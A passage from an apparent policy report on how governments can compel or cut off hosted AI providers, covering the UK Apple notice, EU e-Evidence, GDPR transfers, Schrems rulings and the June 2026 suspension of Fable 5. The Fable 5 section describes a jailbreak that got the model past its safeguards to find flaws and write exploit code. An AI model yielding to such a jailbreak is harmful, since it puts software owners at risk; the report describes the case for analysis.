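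Governments have more control over their own staff, and several banned the DeepSeek app from official devices in 2025. In October 2026 the United States published a much wider order. *USA verbannen DeepSeek aus allen Bundesbehörden* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that civilian federal agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, along with other companies' products developed using DeepSeek's technology. The order does not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence services or classified systems, and agencies had 60 days to request exemptions or more time. InternetUA's *США заборонили використання китайського DeepSeek у федеральних відомствах* (2026) notes that the order describes potential threats and does not establish that every user's data leaked.

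### Britain and Apple's encrypted backups

British officials can use a warrant to obtain data from a company. They can also issue a technical capability notice, which orders the company in advance to make sure it will be able to comply with warrants. Section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* sets the conditions for these notices. The Home Secretary must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve it. The notice can go to a telecommunications operator outside Britain. Parliament defined that term broadly enough to cover services that store or manage communications, which probably includes a hosted chatbot.

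A notice can require a company to remove "electronic protection" applied by the company or on its behalf. That wording does not seem to cover encryption that a customer applies with its own keys before uploading a file. Under section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Home Secretary must first consult the company and consider cost, technical feasibility and the number of users affected. A notice lapses after two years unless the government renews it or adds requirements. The company must comply and may not reveal the notice's existence without permission.

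Apple's dispute with the Home Office is the only case about which much is public. By default, Apple holds the keys to customers' iCloud backups and can open them when it receives a warrant. An optional feature, Advanced Data Protection, keeps the keys to most data on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read that data. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Britain had ordered Apple to keep the ability to access any iCloud data, anywhere in the world. Apple then stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain and challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance cases.

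The government first asked the tribunal to keep the existence of Apple's claim secret, but the tribunal refused. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Press reports soon described a second notice, limited to British users, and dated it to September 2025, although *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, gives July. The tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a new one in July 2026.

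On 19 November 2026 the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that admitting this would damage national security. Crane (2026) explains in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* that this argument failed because the judges inferred that the government had authorised briefings to journalists, and because the government had allowed Apple to brief American officials. Two members of the US Congress complained to the tribunal that this permission did not extend to Congress.

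The contents of the notice are still secret, and nobody has ruled on whether it is lawful. The parties expect a hearing on that in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) said the notice only requires Apple to maintain its existing ability to help the police. Apple argues that the Act may not give ministers power over the security features a company offers. New British users cannot turn the feature on. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), existing users will eventually have to turn it off, but Apple had set no deadline by late November.

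If the government wins, it could use the same power against an AI provider that has designed its service to prevent the provider itself from reading customers' prompts. Because of the secrecy rule, outsiders can't tell whether any AI provider has already received a notice.

### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

Since 18 August 2026, the EU's 2023 e-Evidence Regulation has allowed authorities in one EU country to order a provider in another to produce data for a criminal case, without first asking the second country's authorities to collect it. The regulation applies to providers that offer services in the EU, including American and Chinese ones, wherever they store their data. A companion directive requires them to name an office or representative in the EU to receive orders. Denmark does not take part in the regulation.

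Suppose a judge in Munich is investigating a fraud ring and wants a suspect's conversations with a chatbot whose provider has its European office in Dublin. The judge can order the provider to hand them over only if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least three years or is one of certain listed crimes. The order goes to the Dublin office, usually with a copy to the Irish authorities. The provider has ten days to send the data to Munich, or eight hours in an emergency. The Irish authorities can refuse on listed grounds, such as press freedom, legal privilege or a manifest breach of fundamental rights. They normally have ten days to do so, but in an emergency they have 96 hours, so the data may reach Munich before they object. The provider can object that complying would break another country's law, and a German court then decides. A provider that ignores a valid order risks a fine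 of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

A prosecutor can issue the order without a judge when it seeks a suspect's name and contact details. If the data belong to a business customer such as the Lyon insurer, investigators should normally approach the business itself. They may go to its provider if they can't identify the business, or if asking it might harm the investigation.

The Regulation may not cover every AI service. It applies to services that let users communicate with each other, and to services that process data for users where storage is "a defining component". A chatbot that saves its users' conversations probably qualifies, as does a hosted document index. An API that keeps nothing after it answers may not. Even if it did, its provider would have little to hand over, because an order covers only data the provider holds when it receives the order. The Regulation also creates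 no duty to decrypt, so it gives investigators no equivalent of a British capability notice.

### The regimes compared

The table sets these powers beside the two American ones, criminal orders backed by the CLOUD Act and intelligence collection under Section 702.

| | US criminal orders | US Section 702 | China | Britain | EU e-Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal hook | Provider under US jurisdiction that possesses or controls the data | Communications or computing provider that the US can direct | Any organisation or citizen | Telecommunications operator, including some abroad | Provider offering services in the EU |
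| Issuing authority | Judge; for subpoenas, an agency, grand jury or court | Attorney General and Director of National Intelligence | Police, state-security or intelligence body | Home Secretary, for capability notices | Judge for content; prosecutor for basic account data |
| Prior court review | Yes for warrants, not for all subpoenas | Of the procedures, not each target | None in the articles described above | Judicial Commissioner approves each notice | Yes for content |
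| Notice to the customer | Often none | None in ordinary use | None required; secrecy duty | None; disclosure needs permission | Required, but authorities can delay or omit it |
| Grounds for refusal | Challenge in court, including over foreign law | Challenge in the surveillance court | None in the articles described above | Request for review; claim before the tribunal | Listed grounds, plus conflict with foreign law |
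| Published counts | Mostly from providers | Yearly estimate of targets | None known | Yearly figures on the use of surveillance powers | Yearly national figures, starting in 2027 |

### "Every country does this"

People who use a Chinese service, or who see no point in leaving an American one, often argue that every country orders companies to hand over data. This is mostly true as a claim about legal powers. All these governments can compel a company to help them, often without the customer's knowledge, and keeping data on a server abroad seldom gives full protection. Britain can even order a company to preserve its ability to decrypt data. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reported that Donald Trump called Britain's demand on Apple "something that you hear about with China".

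Companies have challenged American and British data orders in court, but no comparable Chinese case is publicly known. Microsoft resisted an American warrant for more than four years and won on appeal before Congress changed the law. Apple is suing the British government over a secret order, and the judges have ruled against the government twice on secrecy. Independent judges also routinely review the British powers. Starmer (2025) told Parliament that judicial commissioners inspect and authorise their use by more than 600 public authorities, and the commissioners' office, IPCO, includes a chapter of statistics in its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024*.

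China's intelligence law is more fairly compared with the national laws that govern intelligence gathering in Europe, because the EU's e-Evidence Regulation covers only criminal evidence. In France, for example, the Prime Minister authorises surveillance after an independent commission gives its opinion. This process is closer to Section 702 than to a judge's warrant, and a Lyon insurer that moves to a French provider is still within reach of French surveillance.

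Independent review matters most to a customer whose interests conflict with those of the state demanding its data. A European battery maker that competes with a Chinese state-backed company, for example, would want someone outside the government to check whether a request for its design files really concerned national security. British and American law provide at least some independent review, but the Chinese articles do not, and a contract with the provider can't add it.

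## European rules that restrict disclosure to foreign governments

EU law limits when a company may send data abroad and when it may hand data to a foreign government. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. The Data Act protects other data held in the cloud, such as an insurer's pricing tables. Both laws can make it unlawful for a provider to obey an order from an American or Chinese official, though they cannot stop the official from issuing it. A provider that operates on both sides of the Atlantic may therefore be unable to comply with both the order and EU law.

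### Sending personal data abroad

Chapter V of the GDPR lets companies send personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) only on the grounds it lists. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Britain, Japan and South Korea have adequacy decisions, but China does not. The American decision covers only organisations that have signed up to the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The framework had more than 3,700 participants in November, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

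For other recipients, companies mostly use standard contractual clauses. The Commission wrote these clauses, and the parties may add to them but not weaken them. The recipient promises to protect the data, and the people the data describe can enforce many of these promises themselves.

A company that relies on the clauses must also carry out a transfer impact assessment to check whether the law and practice of the destination country would stop the recipient from keeping its promises. If the insurer in Lyon wanted to send prompts to a model in another country, it would list what the prompts contain and which companies receive them. It would then check which authorities could demand the prompts, whether they do so in practice, and what extra protection might help. If no protection is sufficient, the insurer is not allowed to send the data.

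Extra protection is hard to arrange for AI. In recommendations from 2021, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, accepted strong encryption as sufficient protection where a foreign provider only stores data and the keys stay in Europe. The board could not think of any effective technical measure for cases where the provider needs readable data and is in a country whose authorities have excessive powers. The provider of a hosted language model is normally in that position. The insurer could remove names before sending a prompt, but a claims letter often identifies its writer in other ways.

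The assessment has been easier for the United States since 2023, because the safeguards that the US government adopted for the Framework also protect data sent under the clauses. Nothing similar exists for China, so an insurer that wanted to use DeepSeek's own API would struggle to justify this in an honest assessment.

Article 49 of the GDPR adds exceptions, for example where the person explicitly consents or where a legal claim requires the transfer. Regulators read these narrowly, and the exceptions would not cover a claims assistant that routinely sends prompts abroad.

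### Foreign orders and Article 48

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign judgment or official decision that requires a company to disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Under such a treaty, American prosecutors ask the French authorities to collect the evidence for them.

The article's final clause preserves the other grounds for transfer in Chapter V, but lawyers disagree about how much disclosure those grounds allow. On a strict reading, every disclosure has to go through a treaty. The European Commission took a looser view in its brief to the US Supreme Court in the Microsoft Ireland case, calling treaties the preferred option but accepting that Article 49 might justify some disclosures.

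The European Data Protection Board's 2025 guidelines also allow disclosure without a treaty, but the company then needs both a legal basis for handling the data and a ground for transferring it. An American warrant does not provide the legal basis, because a "legal obligation" under the GDPR has to come from EU law or the law of a member state. In 2019 the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor examined CLOUD Act warrants and found that, without an international agreement, companies could lawfully comply only in rare cases, such as to protect the life of the person concerned.

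### The Data Act's rules for cloud providers

The Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025. Its cloud rules cover "data processing services", which it defines as on-demand access over a network to shared, scalable computing resources. This definition clearly includes rented servers and very probably a hosted model's API.

Article 28 requires each provider to publish the jurisdiction that the infrastructure behind each service is subject to. The provider must also describe, in general terms, how it prevents foreign governments from unlawfully accessing non-personal data held in the EU. Contracts must list the web pages where this information appears. A provider with an American parent company could argue that its Dublin data centre is subject to Irish jurisdiction and write "Ireland", even though an American court can order the parent company to produce data stored there. Customers therefore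 still need to find out who owns and controls the provider.

Article 32 requires providers to take adequate technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign government access to non-personal data where that access would conflict with EU or national law. As with Article 48, a foreign order is enforceable if it rests on an international agreement. Without one, a provider facing such a conflict may comply only if the foreign legal system meets three conditions:

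- It requires orders to give reasons, be proportionate and be specific, for example by naming a suspect.
- A court there can review the provider's objection.
- That court has the power to take into account the interests that EU law protects.

The provider can ask a national authority whether an order meets these conditions, and must ask if it thinks the order may affect national security or defence. If the authority says the order does not meet them, or does not answer within a month, the provider may refuse. If the provider complies, it must hand over only the minimum that the order allows.

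An American criminal warrant could well pass this test, since a judge approves it for a particular account and the provider can object in court. A Section 702 directive probably could not, because no judge reviews the individual target. The Data Act is therefore less of an obstacle to American prosecutors than its supporters sometimes suggest. It also does not protect personal data, which remain under the GDPR.

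### Schrems I and Schrems II

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, did much to shape the rules on data transfers to the United States. In 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance, Schrems complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook's Irish company was sending his data there. The regulator considered itself bound by Safe Harbour, an adequacy decision from 2000. An Irish court referred the matter to the EU's Court of Justice, which struck down Safe Harbour in October 2015. The judges objected to laws that gave authorities general access to the content of people's communications and left Europeans with no legal remedy. They also set the standard that protection in the receiving country must be "essentially equivalent" to protection in the EU.

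The Commission replaced Safe Harbour with the Privacy Shield, and the Court struck that down too, in July 2020. It found that neither Section 702 nor the surveillance that the United States conducts under a presidential order was limited to what was strictly necessary. An ombudsperson in the State Department was supposed to handle Europeans' complaints but could not bind the intelligence agencies. The Court upheld standard contractual clauses but told companies to check the destination country's law themselves, because a contract does not bind a foreign government. This instruction led to transfer impact assessments.

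President Biden responded in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086, which limits signals intelligence to what is necessary and proportionate for listed purposes and sets up a complaints process. A policyholder in Lyon who suspects surveillance can complain to the French regulator without having to prove anything. The complaint goes to a civil liberties official in the American intelligence community, and the policyholder can then ask the Data Protection Review Court for a review. The court's judges see classified material and can order the agencies to correct violations. The policyholder receives a standard reply that does not reveal whether any surveillance took place.

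On the strength of this order, the Commission adopted the Data Privacy Framework in July 2023.

### Latombe's challenge

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who also sits on the board of the French data protection authority, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Framework. He acted in a personal capacity. The court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025.

Latombe argued that the Review Court was not independent because it sits inside the executive branch. The General Court found that the rules on appointing and removing the Review Court's members protected them sufficiently. Latombe also objected that American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior independent approval. The General Court read the second Schrems judgment as requiring only judicial review afterwards, which the Review Court could provide. It also found American rules on data security and automated decisions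 close enough to the EU's, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*.

The ruling was more lenient than the two before it. Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, points out that the judges relied mainly on a European Court of Human Rights decision on British surveillance and set aside the Court of Justice's stricter case law on intelligence services.

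Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025) lists four grounds. Two concern whether the Review Court's judges are safe from dismissal and whether an executive order can create a tribunal "established by law". Another repeats the objection to bulk collection without prior approval. The last concerns the President's power to secretly update the permitted purposes of bulk collection. Duball reports that the Court had not ruled by 19 November 2026.

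The Court of Justice may never reach these arguments. Schrems's cases came to it through an Irish judge, but Latombe sued directly, so he must show that the decision affects him directly enough to give him standing. Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains that the General Court skipped this issue and ruled on the merits. A discussion published by the Cross-Border Data Forum notes that the Court of Justice has to examine such issues even if neither side raises them. If Latombe loses on standing, the Framework will stay in force without a ruling from the EU's highest court on whether it is lawful.

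### What has changed in Washington since 2023

The General Court judged the Framework on the law and facts of July 2023, when it was adopted. Courts normally do this in annulment cases, so later events have little formal weight in Latombe's appeal. They would count for much more in a new case brought through a national court, because the Court of Justice took later circumstances into account in the first Schrems judgment. They also matter to the Commission, which can itself suspend or repeal the Framework.

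The lapse of Section 702 in June 2026 has changed little so far, because existing orders still bind providers until March 2027. If Congress never renews it, one of the Court's earlier objections would be much weaker. Bulk collection abroad, the surveillance that Latombe's appeal challenges, would continue because it rests on presidential authority.

President Trump's dismissals at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American watchdog for surveillance programmes, are more damaging. In January 2025 he removed its Democratic members, which left the board with one member when it needs three for a quorum. The General Court cited the board's independence as a reason to trust the redress system. The board also helps choose the Review Court's judges, and EPIC, an American privacy group, describes it as the only body that oversees that court's decisions.

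Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued and won an order reinstating them, but the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2025), suspended it. They had argued that the board could not do its job without a quorum. The judges noted that the Supreme Court had heard the same argument about other agencies and still let the dismissals stand for the time being. The case was still unresolved in November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to protect the board's independence.

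In June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The FTC enforces the promises that companies make under the Framework. Schrems's organisation, noyb, called on the European Commission to withdraw the adequacy decision, which relies on the FTC 259 times according to noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, Talus (2026), the chair of the European Data Protection Board, reminded the Commission that independent supervision is a key element of adequacy and asked it to assess the ruling closely. In November a Commission official said that the assessment was continuing and that the judgment mainly concerned the commercial side of the Framework.

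Christakis, Propp and Swire argue in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* that the ruling stops Congress from protecting officials against dismissal but leaves the executive free to bind itself by regulation, as it did for the Review Court. If a court annulled the Framework only because of the FTC, companies that send data to American AI providers could switch to standard contractual clauses, which do not depend on the FTC. A failure of the protections against government access would be far worse, because it would undermine those clauses too.

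Their account of the ruling is convincing. But a limit that the executive sets for itself can be removed easily, because a president can revoke an executive order without asking Congress. A customer that relies on the Framework should already have signed the clauses, and should know which data it would bring back to Europe if the clauses failed too. Schrems's lawyers were drafting a new challenge in August.

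### A warrant for the insurer's prompts

Suppose investigators in a New York fraud case want information about one of the Lyon insurer's policyholders. The insurer uses an American provider's model under a contract with the provider's Irish subsidiary, and the insurer's prompts are stored in a Paris data centre for 30 days. A federal judge issues a warrant for the prompts about this policyholder and forbids the provider to tell the insurer. The prompts contain both personal data, in the policyholder's letters, and non-personal data, in the insurer's repair-cost tables.

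| | US warrant | GDPR | Data Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it demands | All the prompts covered by the warrant that the provider possesses or controls, wherever they are | No disclosure of the letters without a legal basis and a ground for transfer | No disclosure of the tables if that would conflict with EU or national law, unless a treaty or the three conditions allow it |
| Ways out | Ask the judge to cancel or narrow the warrant out of respect for foreign law | A treaty request, or a narrow exception | A treaty request, the three conditions, or an authority's opinion |
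| Cost of a breach | Contempt of court, with penalties that the judge sets | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Penalties that each EU country sets |
| Whether the customer learns | Not while the secrecy order lasts | Under standard clauses, yes, where the foreign law permits | Yes, before disclosure, unless secrecy is needed for law enforcement |

The provider cannot use the CLOUD Act's procedure for objecting, because neither the EU nor France has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. A 1968 French statute also forbids anyone to send commercial or technical information abroad as evidence in foreign proceedings except through a treaty, with a penalty of six months in prison or a fine. The provider can explain this to the New York judge, but the judge can still order disclosure.

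Prosecutors could avoid the conflict by sending a request through the mutual legal assistance treaty, and a French authority would then collect the prompts. This often takes months, and the provider may delete the prompts in the meantime unless somebody has ordered it to preserve them.

If the prosecutors insist, the provider will probably obey the American court. Penalties for contempt can start quickly and grow daily. In 2008 the US government sought to fine Yahoo $250,000 a day for resisting a surveillance directive. European fines for unlawful transfers can be much larger. The Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 over transfers to the United States and TikTok €530 million in 2025, mainly over access from China. But both cases concerned routine transfers that went on for years. No European regulator is publicly known to have fined a cloud provider for obeying an American warrant,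 and a secrecy order may prevent the regulator from learning about the disclosure.

The provider would carry most of the legal blame, because a processor that discloses data against its customer's instructions is itself responsible for that disclosure. The insurer might still have to explain why it considered the provider's guarantees sufficient.

The outcome could differ for prompts already transferred to the American parent under the Framework. That transfer was lawful when it happened, the parent responds to the warrant in the United States, and the Framework's principles let participating companies depart from their privacy promises as far as a court order requires. The conflict is therefore greatest for data that the customer deliberately kept in Europe.

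Without an EU-US agreement on electronic evidence, a provider facing conflicting EU and US requirements has to break one law or the other. Such an agreement could remove much of the problem, since it could serve as the international agreement that Article 48 requires and give providers the objection they now lack under the CLOUD Act.

### What a contract can still do

The insurer cannot solve this by negotiating a stricter contract. A promise never to disclose data to American authorities binds the provider but not the judge in New York, who will enforce the warrant anyway. The insurer also can't waive the GDPR on its policyholders' behalf.

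A contract can still make disclosure rarer, smaller and more visible. The standard clauses are a good starting point. They require the recipient of the data to notify the sender of a disclosure order, or to seek a waiver if the law forbids this. The recipient must also review whether the order is lawful, challenge it if there are reasonable grounds, and disclose no more than it requires. In the Lyon case, however, these clauses may exist only between the Irish subsidiary and its American parent, so the insurer should get the same duties written into its own contract.

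The insurer can also ask for commitments that the clauses do not spell out, such as referring investigators to the insurer first or telling it as soon as a secrecy order ends. Some providers accept financial liability. Microsoft promised in 2020 to compensate the users of its business and public-sector customers if it disclosed their data to a government in breach of the GDPR. This gives the provider a reason to contest government demands, though users can't claim compensation for a disclosure they never hear about. The contract should also let the insurer suspend transfers and leave without penalty if the Framework no longer applies, and it should set a short retention period, because a provider cannot hand over prompts it has already deleted.

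## When a government orders a provider to cut off access

A government with power over a provider can order it to hand over a customer's data or to stop serving that customer. The service usually continues after a disclosure order, but a cut-off order would leave the insurer in Lyon without its claims assistant, even if nobody had read its data. Short retention and customer-held encryption keys limit what a provider can disclose, but they don't keep the model available after a cut-off order.

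The legal powers also differ. The United States has cut off access through export controls, which restrict what companies may send abroad or share with foreigners, and through sanctions, which forbid dealings with named people.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against being used for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

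Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), he ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign-national employees. The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

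The government may have wanted the worldwide shutdown. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that evening after realising that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick told him this was the goal.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic restored it for some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. His letter did not mention Fable 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* noted. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

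Published figures for the length of the outage range from 18 to 20 days, depending on whether they count to the day the controls were withdrawn or the day service returned, and on whether they include both end dates. Some customers waited longer. The 1 July date in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) applied only to the company's own products, and AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry were to follow "as quickly as possible".

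### Two accounts of the cause

Both sides trace the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Giving the government's side, former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Reuters, which saw a copy of Lutnick's letter, reported that he gave another reason, the fear that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted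 to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed it (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. When the company tried the same tasks on other models, three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could reproduce the exploit. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that nothing about Fable 5 was uniquely dangerous.

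Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, but its claim is specific, and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test. The government has published no technical finding contradicting it, so the public evidence favours Anthropic on the severity of the jailbreak. Something may still have needed fixing. The US official told Axios that two technical bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Anthropic eventually trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would also block more harmless coding requests. There are only the two sides' conflicting accounts of whether the company refused to cooperate on the first day.

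To get its models back, Anthropic also agreed to proactively look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites these commitments from Lutnick's letter lifting the controls.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence. It normally does this by publishing rules, but it can also privately tell a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement applies at once, with no public consultation. According to Just Security, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

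Lutnick's letter relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation covering military-intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these provisions to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

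The order could cover foreigners living in America because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, unless the person is a permanent resident. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic's offices who can access the weights fits the rule well, since the weights are the technology.

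The insurer's staff in Lyon fit it badly, because they only send text to a server and get text back, and the weights never leave Anthropic's machines. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the order, the argument against Commerce depends on the meaning of "release". BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release of it. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

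Commerce could reply in two ways. It could point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to huge numbers of questions. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities this way without seeing its weights. But this resembles reconstructing source code from object code, and the rules don't treat the possibility of such reconstruction as a release. Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, that a model's answer may itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This would cover some answers but would not obviously justify blocking the rest, and Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular outputs.

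The objection to the order is strong under the current rules, but it did little to help customers. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and Anthropic obeyed within hours, though it publicly disagreed. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never need to decide whether they were lawful.

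Congress could settle the question by passing the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill defines "remote access" as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It was still in the Senate Banking Committee in August, and it will lapse unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers think BIS lacks the power to regulate remote access today.

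Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule does not affect the Lyon insurer, but a European subsidiary of a Chinese group could lose the rented servers on which it runs its own model.

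### The argument over a "kill switch"

Europeans had been warning for months that the US government could cut off American technology they depended on, a power many of them called a kill switch. France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, wrote that the June suspension had made the threat real. European and Indian leaders raised their concerns at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains a few days after the order. In July the US State Department replied that a narrow pause is not a kill switch.

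The order was "narrow" in that it covered two models that had been on sale for three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on them. But it applied to every foreign national in the world. It proved to be a "pause", but on 12 June no customer could know how long the outage would last.

The phrase "kill switch" also implies more than the evidence supports. The government had no technical means of turning the models off and needed Anthropic to do it. American customers lost the service too, which makes it hard to see the order as aimed at Europe. CEPA, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the order also hurt cyber defenders. The French council itself thought it unlikely that ordinary services, such as office software and cloud hosting, would face a large or lasting cut-off.

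Still, one private letter removed a commercial service worldwide in an evening, without a judge's approval or a published reason. That matters more than what to call it for a customer deciding how much to depend on a hosted model. According to S&P Global, Kessler suggested to the House committee that the episode had put other developers on notice that his bureau can restrict who gets their new models if they bypass the government's voluntary review. The government may not need to use that power. In late June, while Fable 5 was still offline, it asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. OpenAI agreed without an order, and other customers had to wait.

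### The prosecutor's email account

An earlier dispute concerned the email account of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. President Trump imposed sanctions on him in February 2025, after the court had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. American companies may not provide services to a person under such sanctions without permission. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. The story spread across Europe as proof that Washington could disconnect an international court.

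Microsoft disputed that reading. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and had at no point stopped or suspended its services to the court itself. Khan lost his account in both versions, but neither shows the court as a whole losing Microsoft's services, and the court kept working. It is unclear from either version who took the final step, or whether Microsoft would have cut Khan off if the court had objected.

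Sanctions can isolate a person much more completely than this. The United States also sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the same court, in 2025, and according to the French council he no longer has access to any American digital services.

### What would have kept working

The June order applied to all foreign users of two models, while sanctions restrict one person's access to every American provider. A backup that works under one kind of order may therefore fail under the other, as the table shows. Its last column shows how the law that led to Khan losing his email would apply to a sanctioned customer who uses AI.

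| Arrangement | Order of June 2026 | Sanctions on the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, from Anthropic or an American cloud company, in any region | Stopped | Stops |
| An older Claude model, or another American company's model | Kept working | Stops |
| Open-weight model on servers rented from an American cloud company | Kept working | Stops |
| Open-weight model on a European company's servers | Kept working | May continue, if the host is willing |
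| Open-weight model on the customer's own machines | Kept working | Continues, but American suppliers may not provide support |

A European data centre would not have helped in either case, because both orders applied to the company wherever its servers were. In June, the cheapest protection was to have a second model ready. If the Lyon insurer had built its assistant on Fable 5, it could have switched to Claude Opus 4.8 through the same API that evening, provided it had already tested its prompts on the older model.

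If a government orders a model's developer to cut off access, customers who have already downloaded its open weights can still run it. Open-weight models are usually less capable, though the gap with Fable 5 may be small. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, and notes that American export controls cannot restrict them.

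Even a European host may cut off a sanctioned customer. The executive order behind the court sanctions lets the US government also sanction people and companies that give a sanctioned person technological support. A hosting company that banks in dollars or buys American software might decide that keeping one client isn't worth that risk. The Associated Press reported that Khan's bank accounts in Britain had also been blocked, although the sanctions were American.

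## Sovereign clouds and what they protect against

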